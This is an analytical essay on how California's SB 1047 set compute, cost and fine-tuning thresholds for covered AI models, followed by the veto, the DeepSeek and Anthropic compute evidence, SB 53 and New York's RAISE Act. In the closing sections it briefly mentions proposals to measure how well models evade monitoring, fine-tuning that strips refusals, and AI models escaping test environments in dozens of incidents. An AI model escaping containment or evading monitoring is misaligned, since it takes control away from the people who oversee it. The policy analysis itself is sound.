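When a company publishes a large model's weights, other people can fine-tune it into something the company never tested. SB 1047 had to specify who would be responsible for the result. Holding the original developer responsible would require it to plan for what strangers might do with its model, while holding the fine-tuner responsible could give a startup adapting someone else's model duties meant for the largest AI companies.

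Until June 2024, the bill made the original developer responsible for almost all modified versions of its model. It treated any modified copy as a "derivative model", except for a model trained entirely independently. If a second company had used ten times the original compute to train a published model further, the result would still have been a derivative of the original. Mowshowitz considered this the biggest problem with the earlier text.

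In comments quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use of its model. Mowshowitz rejected the idea that any amount of fine-tuning should end the developer's responsibility. He thought this came close to having no rules for open models, since a developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo.

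The bill's test for fine-tuned models took three different forms between June and August. The costs here assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation.

| Text | When the fine-tuner became responsible | If the original took 10^26 operations | If the original took 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute | 2.5 × 10^25 ($35 million) | 2.5 × 10^26 ($351 million) |
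| 20 June | At 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 ($42 million) | 3 × 10^25 ($42 million) |
| August | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25 ($42 million) | 3 × 10^25 ($42 million) |

### From a percentage to a fixed number

Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar fix, said the rule was based on who had done most of the work. He admitted that it was imperfect and that people could reasonably disagree about the percentage.

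A fine-tuner could not apply the rule without knowing the total compute used to train the original model, which the leading companies did not publish. The same text therefore required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had passed the threshold. Mowshowitz paraphrased this as requiring developers to disclose the number of operations "so we can divide by four".

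The 25 percent rule also left a possible gap, because it specified when a model stopped being a derivative but not when it became a covered model itself. To be covered, a model still had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and the text did not make clear whether the original training counted towards the fine-tuner's total. If it didn't, and a company put 3 × 10^25 operations into fine-tuning a 10^26 model, neither that company nor the original developer would have been responsible for the result.

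The committee's amendments of 20 June closed this gap by making a fine-tuned model a covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that, the fine-tuned model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it. A fine-tuner now needed to know only its own compute. For very large models, the fixed number also shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner at a smaller share of the original training compute, since 3 × 10^25 is 30 percent of 10^26 but only 3 percent of 10^27.

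The committee doubted this figure even as it put it into the bill, partly because OpenAI had said that about 200,000 tokens can change a model's behaviour. With 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer could fine-tune a model with one trillion weights on about five trillion tokens, 25 million times as many.

The comparison is about changes in behaviour, not all of which are dangerous. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests may take very little compute, but the dangerous ability was already in the original model, which is a good reason to hold its developer responsible. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks probably takes much more compute, and there the fine-tuner has added the ability. No single number of operations can separate the two cases.

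Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, instead told the committee that the bill favored incumbents' models and those built on them, which would lead to fewer new models from upstarts. The complaint had some merit, because a company that trained its own covered model would have had to meet the bill's requirements, while one that fine-tuned below the threshold would not. But this difference could only have influenced a company ready to spend more than $100 million on a training run.

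### Andreessen Horowitz's objection

In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that he was wrong to describe the bill as applying only to models that cost over $100 million to train, because it also applied to fine-tuning, "regardless of training costs".

The firm was right that the text would have let a company create a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's for far less than $100 million. The company would still have needed 3 × 10^25 operations, which take about 21 million H100 GPU-hours. Even with faster 8-bit arithmetic, at 39.5 percent utilisation and $1.70 an hour, the lowest one-year contract price in SemiAnalysis's figures for October 2025, that much fine-tuning costs about $18 million. The missing cost test was a problem for later years, when computing might be cheaper or the regulator might have lowered the compute threshold.

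The letter also wrongly claimed that derivatives had no threshold, so that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill's duties applied to developers, and since June it had defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute to make a new covered model. A startup that made only a derivative was not a developer. The bill could still have hurt the startup indirectly if the original developer decided that being responsible for other people's derivatives was too risky and stopped publishing its weights.

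### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener added a cost test two weeks later, in amendments made at the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was responsible for many of them and had offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. A fine-tuned model now counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million worth of computing.

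Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, called the $10 million threshold a "permanent" one to protect open-source development. Spending less than that to fine-tune a covered model would not make someone a developer. "No government agency is able to change this threshold," he wrote, so smaller runs would "never" create obligations.

The agency could not change the $10 million threshold, but the legislature could have changed it with an ordinary law, and inflation adjustments would probably have raised it every year, so "permanent" is a little strong. According to an article in the National Law Review, the inflation adjustment applied to both cost thresholds.

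Calvin also said that the amendments counted only the fine-tuning a person did themselves. An open model may already have been fine-tuned several times before a company downloads it, and the company may not know how much compute that took. If one company fine-tuned a published model with 2 × 10^25 operations and a second company then added another 2 × 10^25, neither would be a developer, even though the total exceeded the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a run on purpose.

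This left the original developer responsible for more of what others did, but another amendment limited that responsibility. A harm now counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or "materially enabled" it. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if someone turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch.

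The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, a change Calvin attributed to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. For startups that fine-tuned other companies' models, the new cost test mattered more than the handover to the Government Operations Agency, because it limited what either regulator could have done to them.

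### What the $10 million changed

At first, the $10 million test excluded no fine-tuning run that met the compute threshold. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the required 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, about four times the minimum.

The bill's thresholds implied a lower price for computing in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. For training from scratch, $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. For fine-tuning, $10 million for 3 × 10^25 operations is about 33 cents per 10^18. Computing therefore had to become three times cheaper for the fine-tuning cost test to exempt anyone than for the $100 million floor to do so.

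The $10 million did limit how far the agency could later lower the compute figure. With *p* again the price of a GPU-hour in dollars and *q* the operations per GPU-hour in units of 10^18,

effective fine-tuning threshold = the larger of the agency's figure and 10^25 × *q* ÷ *p*

At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the second number is about 7 × 10^24.

| Fine-tuning figure set by the agency | Effective threshold | Cost of a run at that threshold |
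|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| 3 × 10^25 (no change) | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | $140 million |

So the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold by about three-quarters before reaching the limit set by the cost test. At the same prices, it could have cut the threshold for models trained from scratch by only about 30 percent. It therefore had more power to extend the bill for fine-tuning, the area that had worried the committee most.

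Mowshowitz expected even this power to disappear. He presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, in which case the agency could raise the figure but not usefully lower it. H100 rents would have to fall to about 47 cents an hour for that to happen in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, or 94 cents in 8-bit at 39.5 percent. The cheapest H100 on IntuitionLabs' list in October 2026 was $1.49 an hour.

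The cost test also limited how the agency could respond to evidence about small amounts of fine-tuning. For a model with a trillion weights, $10 million pays for about 1.2 trillion tokens of fine-tuning at these prices, about six million times the 200,000 in OpenAI's example. The agency could not have written a regulation that made a fine-tuner responsible for a change that cheap. This was a reasonable choice, but it made the original developer's responsibility for cheap derivatives more important.

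### A gap in the definition of a derivative

The wording of the enrolled bill makes that responsibility doubtful. The bill defines a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this clause covers a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

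| | Fine-tuning cost $10 million or less | Fine-tuning cost more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Covered model derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the clause covers only fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $42 million. It excludes the $2 job on 200,000 tokens and nearly everything else people do with published models.

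The likely cause is a slip in the logic. A fine-tuned copy became a new covered model if it passed the compute test *and* the cost test. The copies left over are those that fail the compute test *or* fail the cost test. The drafters reversed the compute test but seem to have carried the cost test over unchanged:

- leftover copies: operations below 3 × 10^25, or cost of $10 million or less
- enrolled text: operations of 3 × 10^25 or less, and cost above $10 million

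The June version had no cost test in either definition, so it did not have this problem. The enrolled bill repeated the wording for 2027 onwards, and the agency could not have fixed this, because it could set only the number of operations.

Lawyers and supporters who summarised the bill described the clause differently. Inside Global Tech wrote that fine-tuned derivatives needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning either test. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes below $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility, which is almost certainly what Wiener intended.

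A court might have reached the same result by reading the clause in light of the bill's purpose. But a developer facing a penalty of tens of millions of dollars would have had a strong argument based on the clause's plain wording, which the drafters had used twice.

Even on the literal reading, the original developer could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning. The bill required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The bill also barred the developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm, and a model that anyone could make dangerous for a few dollars arguably posed such a risk. A fine-tuned copy might also have counted as a derivative if someone had combined it with other software. The gap was therefore narrower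 in practice than the literal reading suggests, and would have mattered most in a dispute over harm that a modified copy caused after release.

### Final passage

The Assembly passed the bill with this wording on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the earlier version in May. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill.

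## From the veto to December 2026: the definition tested by events

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the definition of a covered model. He wrote that the central question in the debate was whether to regulate AI models by "the cost and number of computations" needed to develop them or by their actual risks.

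### The governor's objection

Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

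Moving the thresholds could not have satisfied both of Newsom's complaints. Lower thresholds would have covered more of the small models he worried about, but would also have put more harmless uses under the same strict standards. His alternative was to look at where and how people use a system, which makes sense for a model that helps decide who gets a loan. That approach fits the harms in SB 1047 less well, because someone who wants help building a biological weapon needs only a capable model that is open to the public.

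In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz similarly saw a choice between making developers build powerful systems safely and restricting what people may do with them afterwards. He wrote that nobody could enforce such restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

According to Courthouse News, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes that AI developers need oversight. One reply to the complaint about smaller models is that a law covering too few models still covers more than no law does. Newsom presumably meant his phrase about false security to answer this, since people might relax if they believed the state had dealt with the danger. That could happen, but his message gives no evidence for it.

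Newsom also wrote that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention that the bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027. Discussing that power could have strengthened his argument, because the agency could not change the dollar figures and could narrow the law much more than it could widen it.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to try a small version of that analysis on the bill's definition.

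### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that seemed to support Newsom's reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished the main stage of training in less than two months.

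*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of 2024. Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse, and training it took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about eleven times the chip time DeepSeek used for V3.

The model was far below both of SB 1047's thresholds. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that its training took 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about one thirty-fourth of the compute threshold. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed throughout, 2.788 million GPU-hours would have produced only about 2 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold. DeepSeek's reported cost was about one-eighteenth of the cost floor.

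DeepSeek said that the $5.576 million covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and small experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the data, and it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. It is far too low as an estimate of what a company must spend to build such a model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, criticises single dollar figures like DeepSeek's for this reason. Its largest model, with 32 billion weights, would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100 hour. But the developers also had to try several settings after the main training. For one stage, they trained four candidates side by side, on 256 chips each for 36 hours, to find one good setting. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at the same price. Unstable hardware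 stretched another stage over several days.

But SB 1047's cost test also left out most of the costs that DeepSeek's figure excluded. DeepSeek multiplied GPU-hours by a rental price, which is close to the calculation the bill required. Its figure was therefore a fair estimate of the cost California would have counted, though it misled many readers about the cost of building a model. Doubling the rental price would still have left the cost below the bill's $100 million threshold.

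V3 is weaker evidence for Newsom's objection than it first appears. It was a general-purpose model, whereas he had warned about specialised ones. It also matched Llama 3.1 405B, which used far fewer than 10^26 operations and so would also have been exempt from SB 1047. DeepSeek had therefore not matched a model that the bill would have regulated. V3 did show how quickly the compute needed for a given performance could fall, which was a problem for any threshold set at a fixed number of operations.

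### Sixfold a year

One pair of models can't establish a rate of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. No benchmark is useful for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore put all the models and benchmarks on one scale:

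score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through the tests they share with other models.

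On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

A sixfold rate is twice the illustrative rate of three used earlier for the deleted performance clause, and the difference compounds. At the higher rate, these runs would match a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations:

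| Year | Operations needed | Cost in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation and $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $165 million |
| 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $28 million |
| 2026 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| 2027 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.8 million |

By 2026 the old clause would have covered training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and a year later, runs that a university department might afford. Given this estimate, Wiener's decision to delete the clause looks much better, at least if the aim was to leave startups alone.

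The same estimate makes the final definition look worse. A run of just under 10^26 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to up to 3.6 × 10^27 operations with 2024 methods, and SB 1047 would have exempted it. Wiener's argument for testing models above 10^26 would apply at least as strongly to the model this run produced.

These figures are rough because they assume that one average rate held for several years and applied to small and large runs alike. Any error in the rate compounds each year. Over two years, a threefold annual rate gives a ninefold improvement and a sixfold rate gives a 36-fold one. A single capability score also obscures differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A small model built for one dangerous task, the kind Newsom had in mind, could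 be dangerous despite a modest overall score.

### Frontier models below the compute threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that did not depend on extrapolation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

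SB 1047 would have covered none of the models below 10^26 operations, whatever they cost, so their developers would have owed none of the bill's duties for them. At $2.35 per H100 hour, the computing for a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would have been worth about $149 million. That is well above the inflation-adjusted floor of $103.1 million for 2026.

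For a model like this one, the compute threshold became the deciding test, not the cost floor as Mowshowitz had expected. H100 rental prices fell less than he had predicted, large training runs were still expensive, and better algorithms let Anthropic reach the frontier with fewer operations. He was right that the definition would weaken over time, but the compute threshold also contributed to that.

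The industry coalition that opposed the bill in early 2024 predicted that any compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. The 10^26 threshold lasted longer than that, but by the end of 2026 it no longer separated frontier models from other models.

The bill did not make clear whether a developer's later training of its own model counted towards the total. The answer would not have mattered for the Claude models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure included post-training, the stage after a model's basic training on text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts.

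Reinforcement learning is one reason why a model's capability now depends less on the size of its basic training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after basic training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic ran the evaluations in different configurations, so small gaps between scores may mean little.

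Kaplan was explaining the drawbacks of a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, not writing about SB 1047. Pachocki had suggested that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Anthropic proposed instead to look at what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do themselves. This is much closer to Newsom's wish to evaluate actual risks. It would have been hard to use in SB 1047's definition, though, because the bill's duties began before training, when there is no finished model to evaluate.

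Anthropic's disclosure supports Newsom's objection that a law aimed at the largest training runs can miss some of the most capable models. It doesn't show that small, specialised models are as dangerous as the biggest ones, which was the other part of his objection, because a run of 9 × 10^25 operations is still very large. Anthropic's largest models may well have stayed above the threshold.

### Three models and two tests

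Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models, discussed the disclosure in a comment on backslashN's post. He pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. He thought Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used fewer, and possibly Opus 5.0 too. For Fable 5.0 he used a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

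The table applies SB 1047's tests to that model and to the two discussed above, as if the bill had been in force when their training began. The operation count for Llama 3.1 405B is calculated from its GPU-hours, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation. The costs for Fable 5.0 are based on the same assumptions and H100 prices, although Anthropic may have used other chips.

| Model | Operations | Market value of the computing | Compute test | Cost test | Result |
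|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.9 × 10^24 | $5.6 million at $2 an hour | Fails | Fails | Exempt |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.4 × 10^25 | $77 million to $120 million | Fails | Depends on the average price | Exempt |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | $358 million to $495 million | Passes | Passes | Covered |

For Llama, the hourly price ranges from $2.50, for the cheapest one-year contracts of early 2024, to $3.90, the on-demand price that spring. Its computing would have cost $100 million at $3.24 an hour. Meta could therefore have disputed the meaning of "average market prices" with the state, but it would have had no reason to, because Llama fell below the compute threshold. For Fable, the range is $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, based on one-year prices from October 2025 and March 2026. If Nesov's figure is about right, no plausible average would have exempted Fable.

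Outsiders have been badly wrong about how much compute a model used. Nesov had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. At 39.5 percent utilisation and $1.70 an hour, that run would cost about $181 million, so it would have exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. After the disclosure, he thought the models had probably used less than a third as many operations, which would have exempted them. SB 1047 required no reports about models outside its definition, so the state would have had to accept the developer's word that a model was exempt or go to court for the records.

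In the same discussion, backslashN worried that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities needed. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods had since cut the requirement by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. On those guesses, SB 1047's threshold would have been about right in December 2026. It would soon have been too high, since methods that improve sixfold a year take only about seven months to cut the requirement by another factor of three.

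### The revision due on 1 January 2027

The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue its first regulation on the compute thresholds by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's article appeared. The new thresholds would have come too late to prevent any of the exemptions in 2026.

The agency would also have struggled to prepare, because many public estimates before December would have led it to believe that the 10^26 threshold still covered most frontier models.

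Suppose the agency had learned the truth in time and wanted to lower the compute threshold. The cost floor for 2027 would have been about $106.6 million, which buys 39 million GPU-hours at $2.74 an hour, the price of an H100 in one rental index in mid-October 2026. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, those hours provide 5.5 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have covered some of the models trained with between that number and 10^26 operations. In 8-bit arithmetic at 39.5 percent utilisation, they provide about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold would have added no models.

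The agency could therefore have fixed part of the definition for developers who trained in the slower format, but the legislature would have had to lower the cost floor to cover the rest.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener's next attempt was SB 53. In July 2025 he announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would draw on the recommendations of a group of experts convened by Newsom. Newsom signed it that September. The law mostly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents.

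SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and dropped the cost floor. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes a developer makes to an earlier model. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

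In July 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", the same purpose Wiener had given for the cost floor a year earlier. The figure had risen to $500 million by the time of a later Assembly analysis. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must still publish a general transparency report but does not have the full set of duties.

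The committee's reason explains why the law has a size test, but not why the test uses revenue when SB 1047's used the cost of training. Neither Wiener nor the committee appears to have explained that choice. Revenue has the obvious advantage that companies already calculate it every year, while nobody had settled how to calculate an average market price for computing. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can check and that a developer can apply before training. The cost floor could be applied before training, but it was complicated and hard for outsiders to check.

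The change affects who is covered, as two of the hypothetical runs from June 2024 show. A new company with little revenue that spent $250 million on a run of 4 × 10^26 operations would have faced all of SB 1047's duties, but would face only SB 53's lighter duties. If Google trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $85 million, SB 53 would cover it even though SB 1047 would have exempted it. Wiener told startups in 2024 that SB 1047 was for "only large labs", a description that fits SB 53 better.

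Dropping the cost floor also meant that the effective threshold would no longer rise as computing prices fell. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if the training costs only $10 million. But the law kept the compute threshold, which had failed to cover the smaller Claude models. Anthropic has to publish a safety framework if it trains even one model above 10^26 operations, but even an advanced model below that number doesn't count as a frontier model under the law.

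### New York's change of test

New York's legislature copied SB 1047 more closely. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The pairing that Newsom had vetoed was therefore law for a few months, though it never took effect.

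Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. By then, legislators had agreed to replace the cost thresholds with a revenue requirement, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul made her signature conditional on that deal. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

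The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, gives them as more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

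| Law | Compute test | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Computing for the model worth more than $100 million |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the full duties |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Computing costs above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the full duties |

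The stated reason for New York's change was to match California, which is sensible because a company that operates in both states can use one definition. But that reason doesn't show whether the cost test worked. The test disappeared from American state law without anyone having applied it to a model, and no New York official seems to have publicly identified a fault in it.

Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier AI by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, after AI models had escaped from test environments in dozens of incidents, Newsom announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The baseline standards would apply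 to all AI companies, which is consistent with his objection to SB 1047. The recommendations came from the Government Operations Agency, which under SB 1047 would have been finishing its first revision of the compute threshold that month.
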